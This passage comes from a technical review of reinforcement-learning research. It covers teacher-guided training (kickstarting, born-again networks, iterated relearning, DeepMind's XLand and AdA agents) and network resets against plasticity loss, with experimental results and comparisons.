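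Neither forward nor reverse KL has been consistently better in experiments with language models. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) penalised divergence from a reference built heuristically from the current policy, and found that forward KL did significantly better. It suggests this is because forward KL only stops the model from dropping plausible tokens, while reverse KL forces a close match to a flawed reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite when training a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

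The Plasticity-Preserving KL paper measured how well forward and reverse KL penalties protect an earlier skill in models trained with RL on mathematics and then on chat. It scaled the mathematics results so that 100 means no loss during the chat stage and 0 means as much loss as with no penalty. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 72.9 with forward KL and 26.4 with reverse KL, and its chat results were similar with both. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.3 with forward KL, but with reverse KL it lost more mathematics performance than with no penalty.

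All three studies used the reference to limit change rather than as a stronger policy for the student to catch up with, so they are only indirect evidence about kickstarting.

### Twenty steps in a row

Most tasks need many correct actions before any reward arrives. Suppose success takes 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time. A student that gets each choice right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). Raising its accuracy per choice to 95%, which is less than double, raises its success rate to about 36% (0.95²⁰).

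For problems with several steps, Mei and colleagues' policy gradient multiplies the action's probability and advantage by how often the policy visits the situation. For the student at 50%, the gradient for each correct choice is about 0.0000005. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) shows that learning in such problems can be extremely slow even with exact gradients, though its result rests on a specially constructed problem with many situations.

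A teacher that is right 95% of the time pushes the first correct choice up by 0.45, nearly a million times as much as reward does. But it has almost no effect on the last choice at this point, because the student reaches the twentieth step with all previous choices correct only about twice in a million attempts. If each situation has its own logits, the teacher's average push on the final correct choice is about 0.0000009, hardly more than the push from reward. Once the student makes the first 19 choices at 95%, it reaches that step 38% of the time, and the push rises to 0.17. The push on each choice grows as the student learns the earlier ones, so the student learns the sequence roughly from front to back.

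Until then, most of the advice on later steps concerns situations the student will soon stop visiting. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) likewise argues that, in text, correcting every token after a bad one trains the student in contexts it is unlikely to meet once the update has made the bad token rarer. A neural network may still gain something from such advice, since its weights are shared between situations.

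Giving partial credit for a correct beginning addresses the same problem without a teacher. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) models reasoning as a tree with one correct path. If only the final answer earns reward, every action's estimated value stays at zero until the first complete success. Partial credit provides a signal earlier, but it requires identifying where the correct part ends. Using a teacher's probabilities does not require this step.

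Training on the teacher's trajectories would immediately give the student useful examples of the last step, because the teacher reaches it 38% of the time. Yet in the grid worlds of Czarnecki and colleagues, students that chose their own actions matched the teacher's full performance in about a third as many steps as students trained on the teacher's trajectories. A likely reason is that students in a grid world can usually still succeed after a wrong turn, so they benefit from advice on how to recover, whereas recovery is impossible in the 20-step problem.

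When a task has several steps, "landscape" is also no longer literal. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a teacher term computed on the student's own trajectories, as in kickstarting, is generally not the gradient of any loss. The update adjusts what the student does in the situations it reaches, but ignores how those adjustments change which situations it reaches next. The student therefore has no fixed loss surface to descend, so training on the teacher term and the reward together can cycle forever. Adding a reward for moving to situations where student and teacher agree fixes this, and makes their cycling example converge.

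### Solving an easier problem first

Gradually lowering λ turns an easier problem into the real one, as in the continuation methods that Schmitt and colleagues mention. In the two-action problem, this works with any teacher that sometimes takes the better action. The student's optimal probability of taking that action starts near the teacher's when λ is large and moves smoothly to 100% as λ falls to zero.

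Kickstarting can fail when one choice affects the value of another. Suppose a policy chooses left or right twice and can't see its first choice when it makes the second. Two rights give a reward of 1, two lefts give 0.5, and one of each gives 0. Choosing right more often raises the average reward only if the other choice is right more than a third of the time, so always going left is a local optimum. A student that starts at 50% for both choices has an average reward of 0.375, and RL alone takes it to the best policy, always going right. A teacher that goes right 10% of the time has a higher average reward, 0.415. But a student that copies this teacher and then follows the optimum as λ slowly falls ends up always going left, with a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

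Graduated optimization has guarantees only under special conditions. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) studies a version that blurs the loss by averaging it over a ball around each point, finds the minimum, then halves the ball's radius and continues from there. The paper notes that earlier uses in deep learning "offer no guarantees on the quality of the obtained solution". Its method provably gets as close as desired to the global optimum if two conditions hold at every scale. The minimum must move by no more than half the current radius when the radius halves, and the blurred loss must be bowl-shaped within three radii of its minimum. These conditions ensure that each solution lies inside the next bowl.

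Kickstarting does not smooth the loss, and nobody has established comparable conditions for it in large networks. Some researchers analyse ordinary policy gradients as continuation because random actions smooth the problem, but even there *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) calls the theory "rather scarce". The comparison with continuation explains why a temporary teacher can help, but it does not guarantee that training ends at a better optimum than RL alone would find.

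### Changing the loss or the starting point

An alternative is to keep the same reward loss but start from a different point on it. Mei and colleagues show how much this can matter with their three-action problem, in which the policy took more than 7,000 updates to escape the second-best action. Swapping the starting probabilities of the best and second-best actions brings it close to the best policy within about 100 updates. The average reward at the start rises only from 0.149 to 0.153, so the score at the start of RL is a poor predictor of how well RL will go.

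When a fresh student is trained with SFT and then RL, copying the teacher changes the weights from which RL starts, and the teacher then disappears from the loss. Schmitt and colleagues describe kickstarting as a continuous version of this two-phase procedure that avoids having to decide when to stop copying. In the two-phase procedure, λ, the weight on the teacher's term in the loss, drops from a very large value to zero in a single step.

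The difference is clearest with the bad teacher from the two-action problem. Kickstarting with λ fixed at 1 leaves the student permanently at 17.1%. A student that first copies the teacher exactly starts RL at 10%, but then reaches 90% in fewer than 30 updates using reward alone. However, kickstarting keeps the teacher available while the student explores, which matters in long tasks where an imperfect copy soon reaches situations missing from the teacher's examples. A new starting point doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the left–right problem, an exact copy of the teacher would also move to the worse optimum once RL began.

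Mei and Osband change the update rule and keep the loss and the starting point the same. They weight each action by a factor that depends on its advantage times the negative log of its probability. This factor is close to one for rare good actions and close to zero for rare bad ones. They also analyze the limiting case where actions with negative advantage get zero weight. They prove that, in this case, when the policy puts almost all its probability on a bad action, the best action's logit grows faster than the bad one's, as long as the best action has a large enough share of the remaining probability.

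Copying a stuck policy does not by itself provide a better starting point. If the teacher picks the better action with probability 0.001, an exact copy with one logit per action gets the same push of 0.0005 toward that action. Selecting which samples to copy can help. There is a 63% chance that 1,000 samples from this teacher include the better action at least once, and if they do, SFT on only the best samples would make that action common. Without selection, a restart can still help if the copy differs from the teacher in a useful way, or if its new weights respond better to the same gradients. The second is possible only in policies with shared weights, such as neural networks.

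## 2020 to 2022: copying a policy into a newly initialised network

There are three main explanations for why copying a policy into a newly initialised network of the same size can help. The new network may learn better features, which are the properties of the input that its inner layers detect. Copying may also act as regularisation, which is how Rusu and colleagues explained students that outscored their teachers. Finally, the new weights may respond better to later training. The first two effects should improve the student's behaviour in unfamiliar situations as soon as the copying ends, while the third should appear only when training on reward resumes.

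### Born-again networks

An early demonstration came from supervised learning, where exploration plays no part. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) used trained image classifiers as teachers. For each teacher, they trained a student with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to match the teacher's probabilities for every class. They did this with four versions of the DenseNet architecture on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. All four students, trained without the true labels, had test error rates 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than their teachers. Adding the labels to the loss made all four students slightly worse, though still better than their teachers.

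The effect was less reliable elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, students of the three largest of the eight networks did slightly worse than their teachers. Chance also affects the results, as two students of the smallest DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-100 from different random weights, had error rates of 16.95% and 17.61%. When each student taught the next, the smallest DenseNet reached an error rate of 16.59% in the third generation, but a larger one got worse between the second and the third. A review of the field, *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020), reports that averaging the predictions of successive generations works no better than averaging those of the same number of networks trained from scratch.

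A teacher's probabilities contain more information than its top choice, for instance that a picture of a leopard looks more like a tiger than a lamp. To test whether this information helps students, Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities among all the classes except its top choice. The students' average improvement over the four DenseNet teachers fell from 1.0 to 0.4 points. Students that trained on the true labels, with each image weighted by the teacher's confidence, improved by only 0.1 points on average. Similarities between classes therefore seem to account for most of the gain. Copying may also regularise, which would explain the remaining gain, although differences this small could partly be chance. *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019) instead proposes that students improve because each generation keeps the features the previous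 one learned and adds new ones from the data.

Students of two small language models also predicted unseen text better than their teachers, but only when the loss included the true next words. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the language students needed the true words because their teachers still made many errors on the training text, whereas the image teachers classified their training images almost perfectly. An RL agent that has stalled below the best possible reward is more like the language teachers, so its student probably needs the reward as well as the teacher's outputs.

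### Damage that training scores do not show

In RL, the data keep changing during training, which is a further reason to expect a used network to be worse than a new one. As the policy improves, it reaches new situations, and the returns the critic must predict change too. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) investigated whether such changes leave lasting damage. They began with CIFAR-10, where they could control the data completely.

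Each network was trained for 2,500 epochs, or passes through the data. During the first 1,000 epochs, the training data was altered in one of three ways, and the alteration was gradually reduced to nothing. The last 1,500 epochs used the full, correct dataset.

| Training data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, drawn again every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
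| Wrong labels that stay the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the dataset, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks eventually fit the training images almost perfectly, but the three trained on altered data did worse on new images, and 1,500 epochs of clean data did not fix this. The most harmful alteration kept the labels correct but limited how many images the network saw at first, much as an untrained agent sees only situations close to its starting point.

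Igl and colleagues then trained newly initialised students for 1,000 epochs on the labels that the damaged networks predicted for the training images. These students matched the test accuracy of a network trained on unaltered data. The labels gave only the teacher's top class for each image, so information about similar classes cannot explain the improvement.

The result is less surprising given that the teachers' labels were wrong for only about one training image in 500, so the students were in effect training on clean data from the start. In supervised learning, a new network could be trained the same way on the original labels, without a teacher. An RL agent has no list of correct actions, and most RL algorithms need data from a policy close to the one they are training, so a new agent cannot simply start with data from the end of the old agent's run. The new agent therefore uses the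 teacher's outputs as labels.

### The ITER loop

Igl and colleagues turned this into a training method called Iterated Relearning (ITER), which repeats five steps:

1. Train the current policy and critic with an ordinary RL algorithm.
2. Create a student policy and critic with new random weights.
3. Distil the current networks, which are now the teacher, into the student.
4. Put the student in the teacher's place and discard the teacher.
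5. Return to step 1, and repeat as often as needed.

The student's loss in step 3 has four terms:

L = α_π L_π + α_V L_V + L_PG + λ_TD L_TD.

- **L_π** is the KL divergence from the teacher's policy to the student's, the same direction as in kickstarting.
- **L_V** is the squared difference between the returns that the two critics predict.
- **L_PG** is an ordinary policy-gradient loss for the student's policy.
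- **L_TD** trains the student's critic on reward. It penalises the gap between the critic's prediction for a situation and the reward received plus its discounted prediction for the next situation.

The teacher weights α_π and α_V start at 1 and 0.5 and fall linearly to zero over each distillation phase, while λ_TD stays fixed, so the student trains on reward alone by the end of the phase. The two reward terms are meant to prevent a drop in performance when the student takes over, since it never matches the teacher perfectly. Removing them made the results worse.

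ITER is close to kickstarting with a student of the same architecture, except that the student learns from trajectories in which the teacher chose the actions. The reward terms correct for this by weighting each action by the student's probability of taking it divided by the teacher's. The student can also copy the teacher's critic, while a kickstarted student has to learn its own critic from reward.

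Collecting new data for every distillation phase would slow training down, so Igl and colleagues tested two ways of reusing the data from step 1. In the sequential version, they store the teacher's most recent data and train the student on it afterwards. If the store is too small, the student overfits, and if it is too large, much of the data comes from outdated versions of the policy. In the parallel version, each batch that updates the teacher also updates the student. The teacher therefore changes slightly while the student learns from it, but far less than a policy does when it learns from scratch. The two versions performed about equally well. The main experiments use the parallel one, which needs no storage. It is also easier to tune, because the distillation phase only has to be long enough to avoid a drop in performance when the student takes over.

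### Results in games

Igl and colleagues added ITER to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In Multiroom, an agent crosses one to four connected rooms, opening the doors between them, to reach a goal, and the layout is new in every episode. ITER raised the average return over 12 runs and helped most in layouts with many rooms. They suggest this is because agents solve these harder layouts later in training, when earlier changes in the data have already done more damage.

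In Boxoban, a puzzle in which the agent must move four boxes onto four targets, agents with ITER learned much faster. A distillation phase that worked well at first became too short after about 500 million steps, when the policy had grown more complex, but doubling its length from the start slowed learning. The researchers avoided the problem by ending the network replacements early.

ProcGen, a collection of games that generate their own levels, tests generalisation more directly than the previous two games, which draw training and test layouts from the same enormous set. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. Across six games and 30 runs, ITER improved the average test score, both with plain PPO and with an algorithm designed to generalise better. All these agents already used weight decay, a standard form of regularisation that keeps weights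 small. The researchers chose the games partly for their large gaps between training and test scores, so the average probably overstates ITER's benefit for games in general.

In the game Climber, ITER improved the test score but left the training score unchanged. Similarly, networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments had equal training accuracy but different test accuracy. The unchanged training score in Climber also means that the fresh network did not restart stalled learning on the training levels. In BigFish, both scores rose.

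The game results alone do not prove that changing data caused the problem. ITER trains its students to match all of the teacher's action probabilities, so they may benefit in the same way as born-again networks, whose teachers had trained on fixed data. The parallel version also updates two networks for most of the run, so it uses more computation than plain PPO for the same number of game frames. DeepMind later trained its XLand and AdA agents over several such generations, but for different purposes.

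### Legacy features

Igl and colleagues propose that the CIFAR-10 networks were damaged because networks tend to reuse existing features instead of learning new ones. For example, a network that has seen only a few photographs might recognise ships by the blue around them. That cue works well enough on a larger dataset that training may never replace it with a better one. They call these retained features legacy features.

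If this is right, features that are useless for the final task should do little harm, because keeping them does not improve performance. Partly useful features should do the most harm. The researchers tested this by training networks for 700 epochs on altered data and then 800 on the correct data. This time they kept the fraction of unaltered data constant during the first stage but varied it between networks. After the first stage, they measured how useful the early features were by freezing all layers except the last, retraining that layer on the correct data, and recording the test accuracy.

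Networks whose early features gave an accuracy of only about 30% ended up almost as good as networks trained on correct data throughout, while those whose early features gave around 60% ended up clearly worse. As the researchers had predicted, the half-useful features also left the final networks relying on more separate features, because it takes more poor features than good ones to tell the images apart.

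The good results after nearly useless early training are evidence against another explanation, that the first stage makes the network less able to learn by leaving many neurons dead (always outputting zero). A network with many dead neurons should also have done badly on the correct data. In RL, half-useful features are probably common, because an agent's early behaviour is often a crude version of what it does later. A fresh student avoids these features because it never has to imitate the early behaviour.

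### Resets without a teacher

Damage can also appear during training. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. In an extreme test, they collected 100 time steps of experience from a simulated four-legged robot, updated its networks 100,000 times on that data, and then resumed normal training. The robot had still not recovered after nearly a million more time steps.

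In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step failed to learn the same task. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to an agent with new random weights, and this new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible score. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it. This is unusually clear evidence that new weights help, since the new agent had no teacher.

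Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They applied it to three algorithms, tuning the training settings separately with and without resets. Each score below is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Algorithm and tasks | Weights reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 0.380 | 0.478 |
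| SAC, simulated robots | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped more when an agent trained more often on the same data. With 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance. On tasks that the agent already solved reliably, performance dropped only briefly after each reset. In one task with rare rewards, an agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but learned nothing from them until the researchers added resets. Its lack of progress would usually have been taken for a failure to explore.

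Nikishin and colleagues describe resets as a form of regularisation. Two more familiar forms did not remove the primacy bias: penalising large weights and randomly switching off neurons during training. Resetting the network to its original random weights also worked, which rules out an unlucky starting point as the cause.

After a reset, an agent usually recovers within a few thousand steps because it can relearn from everything in its replay buffer. Emptying the buffer at each reset severely hurt performance. The buffer thus plays the role of the teacher in ITER, as Nikishin and colleagues note. PPO and GRPO normally discard their data after a few updates, so a complete reset would leave such an agent almost nothing to relearn from. Even with a buffer, the untrained network has to act for a while. *AltNet* (2025) reports that this causes large drops in performance, including in a method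 that keeps several networks and resets one at a time. A distilled student can take over from its teacher without such a drop.

### Different measures of lost plasticity

Many researchers now treat primacy bias as a case of plasticity loss, but studies of plasticity loss measure different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises several of them. Lyle and colleagues tested how well trained networks could fit new random labels, and later identified dead neurons, growing weights and less varied features as separate causes that do not always occur together. Sokar and colleagues counted dormant neurons, which barely respond to any input, and found that their number rose steadily during training. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that standard networks lost all plasticity within a few million updates. Their remedy, continual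 backpropagation, keeps replacing the neurons that contribute least, so it needs neither a teacher nor a complete reset.

None of these internal signs reliably shows whether a network needs replacing. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' multilingual pre-training experiments, the share of dormant neurons rose in models with 53 and 106 million parameters. In a model with 12 million, it stopped rising after the fifth cycle of languages, although that model was among the first to lose plasticity and kept getting worse. Average weight size was also unreliable. In the 106-million-parameter model, it fell for 12 cycles while the model's ability to learn was declining.

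Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three small models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these lost plasticity too. So changing data are not the only cause, and reducing the changes a student experiences, as ITER does, may not be enough to prevent the loss. By their fitted curve, a model with one billion parameters would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens of pre-training.

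### Tests in language models

For language models, resetting usually means returning some or all of the weights to their values before fine-tuning, since randomising them would erase the model's knowledge of language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, first repeated the overfitting test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After 200 updates on one small batch, the model trained on the rest of the data but did not recover its mathematical performance.

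The method reuses each batch several times and, before each reuse, moves some weights part of the way back to their starting values. By default, it resets only the attention layers' output matrices. The table shows how accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks depends on how much of the trained weights the reset keeps.

| Trained weights kept at each reset | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.3% | 35.3% |
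| 25% | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| 50% | 43.0% | 37.9% |
| 75% | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| 100% (no reset) | 41.7% | 36.1% |

Partial resets raised accuracy by one or two points. Complete resets took the model almost back to its accuracy before training, which was 37.7% and 35.1%. Each complete reset lost much of what the model had learned because there was no teacher to pass it on.

Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to restored plasticity. In the Llama model, the share of dormant neurons rose from 7% to 59% over 200 steps of ordinary DPO, but only to 17% with resets. Regularisation explains some of their results equally well. When they strengthened DPO's usual KL penalty, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 39.6% over six benchmarks, against 39.9% with resets. One of those benchmarks has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer there would raise the average by more than that difference.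 The lead for resets was somewhat larger in the Llama model, at 28.4% against 27.5%.

Other experiments give more direct evidence that the benefit comes from a renewed ability to learn. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports on a 70-million-parameter language model that had stopped acquiring new skills after long training. Resetting the attention weights that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to restored learning in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what information it takes from those tokens restored it in none. A general regularisation effect should not depend so heavily on which weights are reset.

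In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu and colleagues repaired their overtrained mathematics model without a teacher. They averaged its weights with those of the base model, then reset the neurons most responsible for its overconfident predictions to their base values. RL improved the repaired model more than the overtrained one. The repaired model also did better on unfamiliar tasks than a model whose SFT was stopped at a sensible point. The repair also made the model's predictions less certain, so renewed exploration may explain part of the gain.

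RL can reduce plasticity at different rates. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares pairs of identical copies of one language model. Both copies in a pair received the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. The copies whose rewards depended on their answers learned a new task faster. The amount of earlier training is therefore not enough to predict whether a model would benefit from a restart.

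Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence on features in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, where they treat pre-training itself as the early experience that holds a model back. They pre-trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some much more common than others, then trained it with GRPO. Pass@k eventually fell when RL started from the pre-trained network, but not when it started from random weights. The random network could learn without a teacher because one guess in ten is correct. A language model with random weights would almost never produce a correct solution to reinforce.

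Nguyen and colleagues then examined published language models and found that RL had barely changed their internal features. A linear approximation around the weights before RL closely predicted the trained models' outputs, with a KL divergence between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained with SFT, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. SFT on a teacher's answers might therefore change features that RL barely changes. But one of these SFT models had learned from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, and copying a policy that is still close to the base model would probably change the features much less.

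Old weights can also keep learning after overall performance stops improving. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on hard mathematics problems, it gradually solved more of the test problems that the original model had never solved. It also forgot how to solve some easier ones, so its overall pass@128 eventually fell. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise attributes such losses to interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes the model worse at others. RL strengthens this effect by reinforcing solutions to problems that the model can already solve. A fresh student trained on the same problems in the same way would probably suffer the same interference.

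When language-model developers restart, most return to the base model, which removes the features that RL added but keeps those from pre-training. If the pre-trained features make hard problems difficult to learn, the student will start with the same handicap as its teacher.

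## 2021 to 2024: generations of agents, each taught by the last

In 2021, DeepMind trained five generations of agents in a vast family of simulated 3D games, with the best agent of each generation guiding the next through its early training. As in ITER, every new agent started from random weights. But the researchers also changed the reward, the tasks and the opponents along the way, so the improvement across generations is only weak evidence about whether starting from new weights helps. Two comparisons in which an older agent kept training alongside its student provide better evidence.

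### Five generations in XLand

XLand, the environment for these agents, generates its games automatically. Each game places the agent in a landscape with one or two other players and gives every player a goal, such as bringing a purple sphere near a black pyramid. The other players' goals may conflict with the agent's. An episode lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal holds. The policy receives the goal, but not the reward, as an input.

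In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tested their agents on 11,746 tasks built from worlds and games kept out of training. Some tasks offer far more reward than others, so they divided each result by an estimate of the best that trained agents could achieve on that task. They looked at the 10th percentile of these scores, which an agent matches or beats on 90% of tasks. They also measured participation, the share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward.

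Within a generation, a population of agents trained in parallel, and PBT adjusted their hyperparameters. The tasks changed as the agents improved. Before using a new task, the system let the agent try it ten times and rejected the task if the agent already did well or did no better than random play. At the end of each generation, the researchers picked the best agent as the teacher for the next. That agent also joined the pool of opponents and partners for later generations.

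The first two generations trained on an artificial reward called self reward-play. An agent is rewarded for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again, and so on. Ordinary reward discourages such activity, because moving an object may end a reward that the agent cannot tell it is receiving. Because self reward-play rewards every change, agents learn to handle objects and find ways to achieve many different goals, but they do not learn to stay in a rewarding position.

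In a separate test, agents that trained from scratch with self reward-play and adaptive tasks earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. That share fell as the researchers removed these features, and agents trained without any of them did not learn a meaningful policy.

From the third generation on, agents trained on the ordinary reward and acquired their predecessors' exploratory behavior through distillation. The loss was the kickstarting loss, except that the teacher term applied only after steps without reward. This term had a weight of 4 for the first four billion steps of each generation and then dropped to zero. The fifth generation trained for at least 120 billion steps, so the teacher term was active for only about the first 3% of its training.

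Stooke and colleagues restricted the teacher term because they wanted the teacher to help the student explore, not to serve as an exact model. The restriction also suits a teacher trained on self reward-play. While its goal is unmet, the student copies the teacher's habit of moving objects around until something works. Once the student achieves the goal, it stops copying the teacher, which would tend to undo the goal, and can learn from reward to keep it achieved. As in the laser tag kickstarting experiment, the student gets a useful behaviour from a teacher that learned it where rewards were more frequent.

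| Result on the test tasks | After generation two | After generation five |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

Scores can exceed 100% because the best achievable result is an estimate. Participation, however, had reached its limit. Nearly all the tasks in which the final agent earned nothing, such as making an opponent hold a particular object, were also impossible for humans.

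Most of the improvement was therefore in how well the agents played, and much of it came from the change of reward. The third generation quickly overtook the second because it trained on the reward that the test measures. It also had stronger opponents and more competitive tasks, and none of these three changes requires new weights.

A control experiment comes closer to testing them. After choosing the teacher for generation five, Stooke and colleagues kept training generation four. Given the same amount of further training, generation five overtook it in both the best agent's performance and the population average. Both generations used the ordinary reward, so the reward cannot explain the difference.

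The control is good evidence for starting a new generation, but new weights may not be the only reason it helps. Generation five also trained with the best agent of generation four, and population-based training (PBT) selected its agents by their results with a larger set of players. The entire population also started afresh, which matters because Jaderberg and colleagues had warned that PBT can leave a small population stuck.

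### A small teacher for a large network

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next agent in this line, AdA (Adaptive Agent). AdA plays in a version of XLand with hidden rules. For example, two objects that come close together may disappear and leave a third in their place. The agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, so it can experiment first and then apply what it learned. Its score is the reward from its last attempt divided by the reward of an agent that has trained further on the test tasks.

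AdA's memory is a Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The researchers trained a teacher with 23 million Transformer parameters from scratch, then used it to kickstart other agents for their first four billion frames. The teacher and students trained on the same kind of reward and without PBT, which removes two of the complications in the XLand experiment.

They compared networks with 23 million and 265 million Transformer parameters, each with and without the teacher. Without a teacher, the large network performed poorly compared with the small one after 22 billion frames, but with the teacher it clearly outperformed the small one. The large network therefore had enough capacity to play well, but RL from random weights had not trained it to do so.

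This doesn't prove that the large network without a teacher was permanently stuck. It may only have needed longer to get started. The comparison leaves out the 22 billion frames used to train the other network's teacher, and the researchers do not report how a large network without a teacher would have done after 44 billion. Both large networks also began with random weights, so the experiment measures the benefit of having a teacher, not the benefit of replacing a used network.

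The large network also takes more computation to run. In a related experiment, agents of different sizes had the same small teacher and the same total computation. Performance peaked at about 57 million Transformer parameters and fell for larger networks. When the researchers counted only the computation for updating the weights, and not for playing, larger networks still did better.

### The same network a second and third time

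The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of a fresh student used the 23-million-parameter network as both teacher and student. The researchers trained the teacher from scratch for 25 billion frames and saved a copy. A network with the same architecture but new random weights learned from that copy for its first four billion frames, then continued with RL alone, while the original agent also kept training. Even with the teacher's 25 billion frames added to the student's total, the student scored much higher than the original agent at equal totals. The difference was largest at the 20th percentile, so the student's advantage was greatest on the tasks that agents found hard.

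Unlike the 2018 kickstarting experiments, this one includes the necessary control, which is the same agent trained for longer. Teacher and student had the same architecture, reward and pool of possible tasks, and the student had no advantage in total experience. The result is strong evidence that copying a policy into a new network can be better than continuing to train the old one, even at tens of billions of frames.

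The student still differed from the original agent in having extra regularisation early on, because the researchers found it useful to penalise large weights while it was copying. The two probably also practised on different tasks, since AdA's curriculum matches tasks to the agent's current ability. Each version ran only once. When the researchers trained five agents from different random weights elsewhere in the study, the standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best achievable result. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a large gain, but it could more plausibly explain a small one.

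After the second network had trained for 25 billion frames, bringing the total to 50 billion, a third network learned from it. At equal total experience, the third did better than the second, but the improvement was smaller than the second's over the first.

Citing the work on primacy bias, the researchers suggest that the first agent learned bad representations early in training and that distillation let the student avoid them. This would explain the shrinking gains. The first agent learned its early features while playing almost at random, but the second had a competent teacher from the start, so the third had fewer bad representations to avoid.

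They did not examine the features, though, and the gains could fade for other reasons. If copying mainly acts as regularisation, the gain could fade once the policy has become smoother. Scores may also have less room to rise as agents approach the best possible result. The gains also shrank or reversed by the third generation in Furlanello and colleagues' image classifiers, which had no changing policy to cause early damage.

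DeepMind has trained longer chains. Another AdA experiment tested whether simple environments limit the benefit of larger networks. One of its teachers came from a line of more than six generations that began with agents from the original XLand. This shows that distillation can still work when repeated many times, but the researchers don't report how much each generation gained, so it's unclear whether every generation helped.

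### Continuing with the old agent

An agent that has stopped improving can sometimes improve without a new network. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* describes a DQN whose performance on Atari games had almost levelled off. Further training at the same learning rate produced no improvement, but keeping the weights and lowering the learning rate raised the score by 50% after one million more frames. The same change gave a 25% gain for a DQN that had trained with a better optimiser.

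The AdA comparison does not include an agent that keeps its weights but trains with better settings, so some of the student's advantage might have been available without copying. Before restarting a stalled agent, one could first try lowering its learning rate, which takes much less compute.

A new student is more clearly useful when the developer wants to change the architecture or algorithm, and reincarnating RL is mainly meant for such changes. The researchers transferred the fine-tuned DQN's policy to an agent with a 15-layer network and a more advanced learning algorithm. The student passed its teacher within five million frames. After 50 million, it performed almost as well as the same type of agent trained for 100 million frames without a teacher.

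QDagger is a variant of kickstarting in which the student first trains on recordings of the teacher's play, with a loss that combines imitation and reward. The student then plays for itself, as in ordinary kickstarting, while the weight on imitation falls to zero. In a test on ten Atari games, DQN students learned from DQN teachers that had trained for 400 million frames. After ten million frames of their own, the students beat their teachers in 75% of runs. A student without a teacher reached about 39% of the teacher's score over the same number of frames.

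Ordinary kickstarting did worse in this test. The researchers suspect that its students' performance dropped after the teacher was removed because imitation had distorted their predicted returns. A DQN uses those predictions to choose its actions, so a loss that makes it choose like the teacher can also make the predictions wrong. Agents with a separate critic, such as those in the original kickstarting experiments, do not have this problem.

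The benefit of having a teacher did not always last. In a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run, a student with a larger network outperformed an untaught agent of the same design for the first ten million steps, but the two then converged to similar performance. Continuing to train the teacher gave worse results. Its performance fell after about 15 million further steps, possibly because it had lost plasticity.

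Continuing to train the old weights worked best in a simulator for steering high-altitude balloons. The teacher, called Perciatelli, had trained for 40 days on a more detailed simulator that covered a wider geographical area. One student matched Perciatelli and another surpassed it, but neither did as well as Perciatelli did after further training. The researchers attribute this to the teacher's broader experience. A fresh student can lose useful knowledge as well as bad features. These students had copied Perciatelli's behaviour only in the narrower simulator, so some of what it had learned evidently remained in its weights and did not reach them.

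### Using a teacher to prevent forgetting

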